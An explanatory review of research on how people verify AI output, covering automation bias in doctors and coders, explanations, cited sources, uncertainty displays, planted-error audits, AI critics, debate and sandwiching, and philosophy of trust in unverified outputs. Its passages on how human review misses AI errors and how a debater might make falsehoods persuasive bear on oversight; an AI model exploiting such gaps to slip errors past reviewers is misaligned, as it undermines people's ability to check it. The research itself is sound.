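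These experiments can't show whether people are better off without AI, because the systems were wrong far more often than most users would tolerate. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave wrong answers half the time. If it were right on a share *a* of questions, and people behaved as they did in the experiment, their expected accuracy would be

71.0% × a + 31.5% × (1 − a)

When *a* is about 0.36, this equals the 45.8% that people scored alone. A chatbot that was right more than 36% of the time would have improved their results, and one that was right 90% of the time would have raised their accuracy to about 67%. People tend to check less when a system rarely fails, so they would probably accept more errors from the better chatbot than this calculation implies.

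Marcoccia and colleagues used even less typical questions. When they tried several newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of them failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Participants could not have told from the task that the advice was so poor. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right 75% of the time could reasonably report a confidence of 75. As Moray argued about plant operators, the number of errors people accept does not by itself show that they were careless.

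The experiments also gave people few ways to check. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked up an answer. Someone at home who wanted to know the turtle's colour could find a picture of it. These figures therefore mostly measure how often people accept a wrong answer when they have little other information, rather than how well they check when they try. They are most relevant to a hurried user with no source at hand.

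The catch rate also depends on which errors a study uses. Shaw and Nave used wrong answers that most people find tempting, and absurd answers would have fooled fewer people. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by using natural errors, but they kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. None of the three studies used a random sample of the errors people meet in ordinary use, so none gives a catch rate that applies to AI in general.

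### Doctors and faulty recommendations

Professionals know more about the subject and have more reason to be careful, but they also accept wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

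The comparison group had good advice, so the difference combines the harm from bad recommendations with the loss of good ones. It shows that the training had not been enough to protect the doctors, but not that they would have done better without AI.

Experience seems to help people catch AI errors, but not enough to prevent a large drop in accuracy. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right on about a fifth of scans and the most experienced on fewer than half.

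### Silent defects in a coding agent's work

Many people now review agents' finished work, which gives them more to inspect than a single answer. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people completing Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants needed only a basic knowledge of Python, so the results may not apply to professional developers. The agent's code was correct on some tasks, and on others it contained either a defect that made the automatic checks fail or a silent defect that the checks missed. The researchers recorded participants' clicks, typing, gaze and heart rate, and asked about their confidence.

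When the checks failed, people readily identified the code as faulty, but they often missed the silent defects, even when they were highly confident in their judgement. Dissanayake and colleagues found that some people missed them because they made only checks that would have been the same for any task. Others never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and some saw such evidence but misinterpreted it.

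A silent defect can produce a result that looks reasonable, as in the sales analysis that left out undated transactions. Running the program again or reading the agent's summary will not expose the mistake. To find it, the user has to think of a case that might go wrong, try it, and know the correct result. Someone can therefore review the work for a long time without testing the part that is broken.

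Before this experiment, the same researchers had interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Several said they checked less when a task mattered little, when they were short of time, or after the system had done well for a while. These are reasonable grounds for saving effort, and some people did so deliberately, but others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One said that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". Another rarely looked at what a coding agent was doing "unless it is not working", which catches errors that make the program fail but not silent ones.

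### Rejecting advice that is right

People also ignore good advice. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave this tendency its name. In their experiments, people chose whether to base their pay on forecasts from a statistical model or from a person, often themselves. One task was to predict how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the person. They seemed to forgive human errors more easily than the model's.

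Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found what looks like the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. They asked people for numerical estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then showed them advice and let them revise. People moved further towards the same advice when told that it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Experienced national security forecasters, however, relied on the algorithm's advice less than ordinary people did, and their estimates were less accurate as a result.

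The two findings are compatible because the participants had different evidence. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, people generally had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, so they relied on what they expected of algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion mainly among people who had seen the model fail. Under Irlenbusch's definitions, which take such evidence into account, people who rejected a model they had seen outperform them were under-relying. Someone who follows an untested algorithm has no such evidence to ignore, though the advice may still be wrong.

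Whether people commit to an answer before seeing the advice probably matters too. Marcoccia and colleagues cite experiments on advice from other people, in which participants who answered first typically moved only about a third of the way towards the adviser's answer. Similarly, Schemmer and colleagues' participants, who judged each hotel review before seeing the AI's verdict, usually kept their first answer when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot before working anything out, and seldom overruled it. Asking for an answer first may therefore lead an experiment to find too little reliance on AI when it would otherwise have found too much.

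People do not always stop relying on AI after seeing it make errors. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people learned after each question whether they had been right, yet faulty advice still lowered their accuracy. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that a chatbot writes a new explanation for every question, so users may judge each answer separately and not take one mistake as a sign of more to come.

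People can also lose the benefit of a good system by not consulting it. Even on questions for which Shaw and Nave's chatbot was set to give the right answer, people with access to it were wrong 29% of the time. They consulted it on 54.4% of these questions and rejected its answer on 7.3% of those, so overruling it can explain only about 4 of the 29 percentage points. Nearly all the rest came from questions on which they didn't consult it. Many people were probably sure of the answer that seemed obvious and saw no need to ask, so this doesn't necessarily show distrust.

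### What people say about their checking

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for a project by Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI results at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did. Another 24% said they checked rarely or never. Some of these people trusted the system, while others used it only for unimportant things or thought checking defeated the purpose of saving time.

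These answers are consistent with the experiments. Someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say "sometimes" and still accept most of the wrong ones. People also mean different things by "checking". Only about a quarter of those who answered mentioned comparing the result with another source, such as a website, which is what this report means by verification. Others said they read the answer through and looked further if something seemed off. The share who compare sources may be higher, because the question was open-ended and some people gave very short answers.

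About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this habit will miss errors that are hard to spot. Suppose a user gets 100 answers, of which ten are wrong, and only two of the ten look odd. If the user checks only the answers that look odd, they will find those two errors and miss the other eight. They can honestly report checking whenever they saw a reason to, and may come to believe that the system is wrong only 2% of the time.

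In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 researchers' descriptions of a recent task and how they had decided whether the AI's code was acceptable. Of these researchers, 52.8% said they had run the code, but only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by another person. Running code shows whether it crashes, and someone who knows what output to expect may notice if it is wrong. But researchers often write programs to find answers they don't yet know, so they may mistake the effect of a silent defect for a real result.

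The respondents also rated their confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable link between this confidence and the checks respondents reported. Confidence was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and how well they thought they could do the task themselves. Programming experience made little difference to the kinds of checks they described, but respondents with less experience trusted the AI more than themselves, while those with more experience trusted themselves more than the AI.

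These were people's own descriptions of a single task, and some may have left out steps they took for granted. In other surveys, people may exaggerate how much they check because checking sounds responsible. Yet some say they would not check at all. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested a system that helps researchers review the literature on a topic and requires them to approve each stage of its work. After a short session, 22 of the 63 participants said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. Requiring approval does not ensure that such users read what they approve.

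## What helps people check AI output

Designers can fairly easily make users more cautious about an AI system or more willing to follow it. It is harder to help users reject its wrong answers without also rejecting more of its right ones. Most tested remedies changed how often people followed the AI more than how well they chose when to follow it. The main exceptions were remedies that made the AI's answers quicker to check.

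### Explanations

Explanations are supposed to expose bad reasoning, so that users can tell when not to accept an answer. Early studies seemed to show that they improved people's decisions. But the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it more often would have raised their scores. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore tested explanations on tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate. (Guo and colleagues later re-analysed the part of this experiment that used law school admission questions.)

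The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were favourable, or answered the admission questions. Some saw the AI's answer with its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the answer. For the admission questions, it was a short argument written by the researchers.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88%. Explanations made little difference overall because they tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. The admission questions suggest a possible reason, since the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every answer, including the wrong ones, and readers couldn't tell from a convincing argument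 whether the answer was right.

The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people did about 5% better with an explanation than with the AI's confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on this task themselves and so learned to rely on it less.

They also tried highlighting the evidence for both possible verdicts when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their overall accuracy did not improve, perhaps because doubting the AI's answer was not enough to help them find the right one. When experts chose the highlighted words for the beer reviews, people were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence, although more of them found its help useful (70% compared with 57%).

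Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people ignore explanations when checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this with mazes. A simulated AI named the exit that a path led to and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only its answer, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Wrong routes always crossed a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the error.

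The highlighted route made no clear difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest, which were 50 squares wide, people with the route accepted fewer wrong answers and seemed more accurate overall. Solving a maze of that size takes much longer than following a line through it. On medium mazes, the researchers also tried writing the route out as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which is tedious to follow, and this did not reduce overreliance. Paying people more for right answers did reduce it. The cost rule would predict these results, since a clear route makes checking easier and higher pay raises the loss from a mistake.

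Mazes suit this theory unusually well because every wrong explanation contained a visible error. But a chatbot that misreads a contract can give an explanation with no visible error, so the user would have to read the contract to find the mistake.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, reach a similar conclusion from published experiments. They list 29 comparisons and ask whether people working with AI explanations did better than either the people or the AI alone. In five of the 29, the explanation let people verify the answer, and all five showed this gain. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but people did just as well with only the AI's answer and confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known, and another reviewer might have classified some of them differently.

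Their argument also explains why a truthful explanation may not help people check AI output. Highlighting can accurately show which words in a review influenced a model's verdict, but the reader may still be unable to tell whether the verdict is right. A reader can check a model's answer against a passage from a trusted source that contains the answer, even if the model didn't use that passage in its reasoning.

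### Sources and contradictions

In a 2025 experiment on factual questions, Kim and colleagues found that explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong AI answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI cited sources or when its explanation contained a noticeable inconsistency. Explanations also made people rate the answers more highly and ask fewer follow-up questions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how users handle invented information, summarises these results and suggests that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete.

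Contradictions help people check AI output because readers can spot them without an outside source. If a chatbot says that a bridge opened in 1932 and later says that builders finished it in 1934, at least one of the dates is probably wrong. But many wrong answers are consistent, so the absence of contradictions is only weak evidence that an answer is correct. Training a model to produce fewer contradictions may remove this warning sign without making the answers more accurate.

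Sources can affect people who never read them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier question-answering experiment in which people opened at least one of the cited sources only 22–28% of the time. They suspect that much of the sources' effect came from their credibility. If so, a respectable-looking link might also make a wrong answer more convincing.

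Warren and colleagues therefore put the evidence in the same window as the answer. They gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI verdict. Half of the verdicts were right. Participants could open two documents the AI had used, then accept the verdict or say the claim needed more research. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim they assessed, and only three never opened any. Participants accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

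The AI also explained its verdict to one of the three groups and its uncertainty to another. Neither explanation reliably changed how often people accepted right or wrong verdicts, but both seem to have led people to read less. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

All the participants had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents improved their decisions. The task also encouraged reading, because people had to assess the AI and had up to five minutes for each claim. In an early trial, participants concentrated so much on the documents that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task to make them consider it.

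The researchers also removed the names of the sources and told people to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants looked for other signs of quality and trusted documents more if they contained statistics. Outside an experiment, the user would have to judge whether each source is reliable. The AI also chooses which sources to cite, so a user who reads only those may miss evidence against the answer.

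### Displayed uncertainty

A system can also show how unsure it is, so that users know where to check. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants who saw an AI's answer and confidence score did better than both the AI and unaided people. No one in the experiment saw the answer without the score, so the gain may have come from the answer alone.

A chatbot's answer can contain many claims, some more doubtful than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed information about uncertainty helps. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw either a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words the model was least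 sure of. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and the researchers found no sign that this effect depended on whether the AI was right. People who saw the diagram agreed with the AI about as often as those who saw no scores, but they checked less. They opened links on an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56%, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%.

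Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have been clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. But their judgments were no more accurate. The scores also came from the same model as the answer, so someone who reads them instead of opening a link is in effect relying on the model's assessment of its own work.

The researchers used the model's uncertainty scores without adjusting them, though they knew such scores are often overconfident. Scores that separated right claims from wrong ones more reliably might have helped. The three displays also differed in how they calculated uncertainty and how they looked, so the level of detail may not fully explain the different results.

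### Warnings about a system's limits

Many chatbots carry a general warning that they can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which such a warning did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses. This is unsurprising because the same warning appears beside right and wrong answers, so it can't help anyone tell them apart.

Specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which people caught more errors across three kinds of task when they had descriptions of where the AI tended to fail. For example, a lawyer who knows that a tool often confuses the two sides in an appeal can check for that every time. But someone has to find the pattern first, and the description may become outdated when the developer updates the model.

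Telling people that a system is fragile helps them less in deciding which answers to doubt. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the United Kingdom to rate an AI's predictions about whether skin lesions were cancerous. Beforehand, one group learned that small changes to a photograph, such as rotating or blurring it, could greatly change the prediction. Other groups saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, and one group saw no examples.

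People who learned about the fragility rated individual predictions differently from the group that saw no examples, and their ratings were better calibrated on some measures. But the effect was inconsistent and did not appear in a questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole. The examples made almost no difference. Ratings also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants did not find out which predictions were right.

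### Answering first

Another approach makes people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several versions, which they called cognitive forcing functions, on decisions about nutrition. In one, people had to commit to their own answer first, and in another they had to wait for the AI's suggestion.

People accepted fewer wrong suggestions under these conditions than when they saw only the AI's answer with an explanation. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people also accepted fewer right ones. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which gives a company that wants satisfied customers a reason not to use those designs.

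Answering first also takes time, and for a task such as summarising a report, it removes the reason for using AI. A user can do something quicker instead, such as noting the rough size of an expected figure or listing three points the summary should contain. This would at least give the user something to compare the output with, although the experiments did not test it.

Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three other interventions on admission test questions and numerical estimates. According to Blanchard and colleagues, these were a disclaimer, highlights marking uncertain parts, and advice that implied the answer without stating it, leaving people to work it out. The interventions reduced over-reliance but did not reliably improve appropriate reliance (following right advice and rejecting wrong advice).

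For example, suppose an AI gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a user accepts 90% of each. A warning then makes the user accept only 70% of each. The user now accepts 14 wrong answers instead of 18, but also rejects 16 more right answers. The user has become more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The warning could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may well be true for drug doses but probably isn't for choosing a restaurant.

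### Feedback on past decisions

People could also learn from finding out which of their decisions were right. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment saw the correct answer after every question, and some said this changed how they used the AI, which the researchers called Marvin. One person judging book reviews stopped taking its advice after getting two answers wrong. Another, judging beer reviews, began by deciding alone, got several wrong, and then "just switched to going with Marvin's recommendation every time."

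Both people had learned something about how accurate the AI was on average and adjusted how often they followed it, but neither described learning to recognise its mistakes. To learn that, people probably need feedback that reveals a pattern, such as the AI misreading reviews that begin with praise and end with a complaint. Everyone in this experiment received feedback, so we can't tell from it how much the feedback helped. Feedback did not stop Shaw and Nave's participants from following faulty advice.

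People who check AI output at work tend to get slow, one-sided feedback. A lawyer will find out that a case was invented if the judge notices, but probably won't find out that a citation they rejected was sound. A firm can provide faster and fuller feedback by testing its reviewers on documents whose errors it already knows.

### Planting known errors

Planting errors is a way to measure a reviewer's catch rate, the *d* in the cost rule. Airports do this with the staff who check X-rays of luggage. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then shows screeners whether they spotted them.

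The calculation is simple:

catch rate = planted errors found / errors planted

Suppose a firm plants 20 errors in AI-written memos and a reviewer finds 14, a catch rate of 70%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so a test of this size can identify a very poor reviewer but can't reliably rank two decent ones.

The same test can give a rough estimate of how many genuine errors remain:

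estimated genuine errors = genuine errors found / catch rate

If the reviewer also found seven genuine errors, the estimated total is 7 / 0.7 = 10, so about three are still in the memos. This assumes that genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If the reviewer finds only 35% of genuine errors, there were about 20, and about 13 remain. Somebody who invents errors for a test may choose obvious ones, such as a wrong date, and forget subtler ones, such as leaving out a case the memo should have cited. The firm can reduce this problem by planting copies of mistakes its AI system has made before.

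A reviewer who flags every paragraph will catch every planted error, so the test also needs documents that are known to be correct. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, sets out a procedure that uses both. It tests an AI system that evaluates students' laboratory results, but most of the steps would also work for human reviewers:

1. Take a case whose correct answer someone has established independently.
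2. Copy it and change one fact, leaving the wording otherwise the same.
3. Give each version to the evaluator in a fresh conversation and ask for an ordinary evaluation.
4. Say that a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong, without saying what.
5. Ask for a line-by-line search for anything impossible or inconsistent.
6. Score the replies by hand, counting errors caught, errors missed and false alarms on the correct version.

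Lavinda tried this on the free version of ChatGPT in July 2026, using one correct and five faulty versions of results from the synthesis of adipic acid, a common student experiment. ChatGPT identified three of the five faults at first, including a yield of 121%. It identified the other two after it was told about the teaching assistant's doubts, so no faults remained for the line-by-line search.

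One of the faults ChatGPT missed at first was a starting volume of 2.75 litres instead of 2.75 millilitres. It used the wrong volume, identified a different ingredient as the one limiting the reaction, and reported a plausible yield of 51.2%. It later identified the unit error but left the yield at 51.2%, although the correct figure was about 55.5%. Lavinda therefore recommends scoring detection and correction separately. The same would apply to a human reviewer who spots a wrong figure in a table but forgets to update the total.

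ChatGPT kept the right yield for the correct version, but after the prompt about the teaching assistant it also raised some speculative doubts, though not a clear false alarm. Tests need to include correct cases because a prompt that makes an evaluator find more errors may also make it doubt sound work.

The trial was small, with one run of each version, and Lavinda scored the replies knowing which was which. Some faulty versions changed more than one fact. The last three requests came in a fixed order within one conversation, so it isn't clear whether the mention of a teaching assistant mattered or whether any second request would have worked.

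A firm could compare how well human reviewers catch errors in routine reviews and when asked to search for them. Someone who finds an error only when asked to search has the skill but is not using it in routine work, so more training in the subject would probably not help much. The firm should use different documents for each type of review, because asking people to search alerts them that something may be wrong.

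To use this method, somebody has to make the faulty documents, keep a record of every planted error, and remove them all before the work reaches a client. Planting also makes errors more common than usual, and people who find errors regularly are likely to check more carefully. This may be a benefit in itself, but it means the measured catch rate may be higher than the rate when nobody is planting errors.

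### AI critics

Reviewers in such a test can at least understand the document. When an AI system produces work that its user could not have done, such as a long program, the user may need another AI system to help check it. One option is a critic, a model that points out possible faults in another model's output.

A criticism is often much easier to check than the whole work. Someone who could not review a thousand lines of code may be able to confirm that line 40 fails when a list is empty. But if the critic finds nothing, the user has no similar way to confirm that the code is sound. Critics also report faults that don't exist, and a critic that reports more of the real faults tends to report more false ones.

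In 2024, OpenAI tested CriticGPT, an AI critic for computer code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) summarises the test as showing that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. This leaves open whether the person adds anything, a question that also applies to AI judges that score other systems' work.

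### Debate between models

Someone using a critic hears only one side. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. They hoped it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one. If one system claims that a past decision supports a lawyer's argument, the other can point to the paragraph where the court says it is deciding a different question. The person judging then needs to read only that paragraph.

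Debate works only if the judge can recognise the better argument. A skilled debater could make a false answer sound as good as a true one, particularly when the judge needs expert knowledge to assess the decisive point. Khan and colleagues (2024) obtained encouraging results with questions about stories that the debating models could read but the human judges could not. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. Jain and colleagues conclude from this and other early work that debate helps only when the debaters know something that the judge doesn't.

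### Testing non-experts against experts

Researchers can't tell whether a critic or a debate has led people to the right answer unless somebody knows the answer. One solution is to choose questions that experts can answer and the participants can't. The participants work with an AI system but get no help from the experts, and the researchers then compare the two groups' answers. This design is often called sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between the participants' and the experts'.

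Bowman and colleagues (2022) ran an early test with two sets of multiple-choice questions. Participants discussed each question with a chatbot that was often wrong. They did better than both the chatbot alone and people without its help, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes. The researchers used existing answer keys in place of live experts. For one set, about long passages, they created "non-experts" by limiting reading time.

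The design can show that a kind of help works on questions experts can answer, but this doesn't guarantee that it will work on questions nobody can answer yet, where people would most like to use it. An AI may make different mistakes on harder problems, and participants may find those mistakes harder to notice.

### A recent test of several kinds of help

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, used a similar approach to compare several kinds of help on the same task. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users, and had high-quality raters label each as accurate or inaccurate. Online workers then judged the sentences, and the researchers scored their judgments against these labels.

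They also built an AI fact-checker. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual workers. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on only 60.5%, while a majority vote of the workers was right on 71.3%.

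The researchers therefore gave the 280 sentences to people and let the AI decide the other 1,638, of which it got about 92% right. This raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. They chose the 62% threshold because it gave some of the best results on these sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

They then tested whether the fact-checker could help people check the 280 sentences that were hardest for it. Separate groups saw different parts of its output. The table shows how often individual workers were right when the fact-checker's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

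| What workers saw | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the combination of search results and selected quotations helped when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but it made people accept more of its errors, as explanations had for Bansal and colleagues. Search results alone made no clear difference, so choosing the relevant passages seems to have been the useful part of the AI's work.

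The two opposing arguments were a very short debate, with one statement from each side and no chance to reply. Perhaps they had no effect because the workers ignored them. The workers could also search the web themselves, so the AI had less of the private knowledge that seems to make debate useful.

The quotations may have helped partly because they were often good even when the AI's verdict was wrong. An AI can find the right passage but misread it, and a person who sees only the passage may still read it correctly. The quotations were also guaranteed to match the web pages word for word, so workers didn't have to check whether the AI had invented them, as they would with a chatbot that quotes from memory.

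In a further round, the researchers collected more judgements from people who saw the quotations and took a majority vote. When they used these votes for the 280 hardest sentences, overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because workers from earlier rounds could take part again. The result may not extend far beyond checking facts, because Shi and colleagues tested more varied tasks and found that people with AI help corrected fewer of the AI's errors.

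Individual workers without help continued to improve, and in a final round they were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, compared with 75.1% at the start. The quotations no longer made a clear difference on the hardest sentences, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence now made people significantly less accurate than giving them no help. A company that introduces an AI assistant because it helped new reviewers should therefore repeat the test once those reviewers have had some practice.

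## What users must take on trust

Someone who checks an AI output always uses something that they are not checking at the same time. A lawyer who looks up a case relies on the legal database, and a fact-checker who reads a quotation relies on the web page it came from. This suggests a general argument that checking can never remove the need for trust:

1. To check an output, a person compares it with something else, such as a record, an instrument reading, an expert's opinion or their own memory.
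2. The comparison does not test that other thing.
3. Testing it would take a further check, which would rely on something else again.
4. Nobody has time to make all of these checks.
5. So everyone who accepts an output relies on something they have not verified.

Philosophers call this a regress, because each check relies on something else that also needs checking. If the lawyer doubts the database and asks the court for its own copy, she relies on the clerk to send the right file. Even a mathematician who checks a proof in Lean relies on Lean's kernel, the compiler that translated the kernel into machine instructions, and the processor that runs them.

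The argument seems sound, but it applies only to one person at one time. It doesn't follow that there is something nobody can ever check. An inspector who checks nine of a building's ten rooms on each visit leaves one unchecked, but it need not be the same room each time. Similarly, the lawyer can use the database today and compare it with court files next week.

### Whether such trust is merely subjective

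Even if everyone's checking stops at something unverified, accepting an output need not be a matter of personal feeling, because people can have evidence about things they have not verified. A lawyer may never have compared a legal database with the court's files, but other lawyers use it every day against opponents who would gain from exposing a false entry. If false entries were common, the lawyer would probably hear about them and trust the database less. That trust is at least partly warranted, because it depends on how good the database is. Someone who trusts a chatbot because they like its name has no such evidence, so their trust can fairly be called merely subjective.

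People with the same evidence may still stop checking at different points. One lawyer may look up every citation because a mistake could end their career, while another may check less because nobody else will read their notes. The stopping point depends on the person, but it isn't just a feeling, because it reflects how much an error would harm them.

"Unverified" can also mean several things, and what a user can go on differs between them:

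| Situation | Example | What the user can go on |
|---|---|---|
| The user has not verified it, but somebody else has | A well-known court decision that the AI cites correctly | The word of people who have checked |
| Nobody has verified it | A sales total that the AI calculated this morning | A check of their own, or the system's record on similar work |
| Nobody can verify it | An AI summary of a meeting that nobody recorded | The system's record on meetings that people did record |

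The first two rows are easy to confuse. A sentence in a textbook has usually had an author, an editor and many readers, any of whom might have noticed a mistake. A chatbot's answer can read just like a textbook although no one has seen it before. An output can also move from one row to another. Nobody can verify a forecast until the outcome is known, and an unverified AI-written proof moves to the first row once someone has checked it.

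### Believing something because an expert does

Philosophers studied reliance on other people's verification long before chatbots. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) points out that he believes many things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argues that these beliefs can still be rational. If Anna has good evidence for a claim, and Ben has good reason to think she does, then Ben has good reason to believe the claim, even if he could not understand her evidence.

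Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because a layperson who insists on judging everything personally will hold cruder and less reliable beliefs. Ben can ask other experts about Anna, but then he depends on them too. Experts also depend on each other. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the team got a particular number in it. He thinks we must say either that people can know things without having the evidence, or that the group knows the result although no single member does.

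In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi (2007) rejects Hardwig's claim that people like Ben have no evidence of their own, but agrees that experts depend on each other. It seems natural to count a competent expert's word as evidence. Whether or not it counts, Ben's belief is only as well founded as Anna's.

Hardwig also says that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. With an AI output, there may be no such person. Somebody once had evidence for a fact that a chatbot repeats from an encyclopedia, but nobody ever had evidence for a court case it invents, and the user can't tell the difference from the answer alone. The sales total may be correct even though no person has ever had the evidence for it.

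Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, sees AI-based science as a problem for the usual view of science as a network of people who trust one another. Koskinen considers whether an AI system could partly take a person's place in that network. But nobody can hold the system responsible for its results, so scientists can only rely on it, not trust it.

### Reliability when nobody can follow the process

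A computer's reliability could instead justify believing its output. Durán and Formanek (2018) defend this view for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. They call a process essentially opaque if people, given their limited time and mental capacity, cannot access and examine every step that matters. Someone who understands a processor's circuits could justify each step of a program that prints "hello world", but many scientific programs have far too many steps for anyone to do this.

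Computational reliabilism says that a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, that is, if it gives true results most of the time. It is adapted from a more general theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck.

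Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification and validation, which here mean checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the real world
- robustness analysis, which tests whether different models give the same result
- the history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge

They consider expert knowledge a rather weak source by itself, because an expert's view can be idiosyncratic, and consider verification and validation stronger.

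Only some of these methods carry over to language models. Verification in this narrow sense has little to check, because no set of equations defines the right answer to a legal question. Validation still works, because testers can compare answers with ground truth. Robustness analysis needs models that differ in structure. In Durán and Formanek's example, researchers compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic, one that represented individual people in Italy and one built around travel between populations. Comparing two language models trained on much the same text is a weaker test, since they may have learned the same mistakes.

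In a later chapter, Durán extends the theory to other algorithms and contrasts it with the view that users need to see how an algorithm works. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies the theory to medicine and argues that doctors can have good reason to trust an AI system's results without seeing how it works. This seems right for a well-tested system, and it fits the experiments in which showing people an AI's reasoning often failed to help them catch its errors. But a user who knows that a system is reliable "most of the time" still doesn't know whether a particular result is one of the exceptions.

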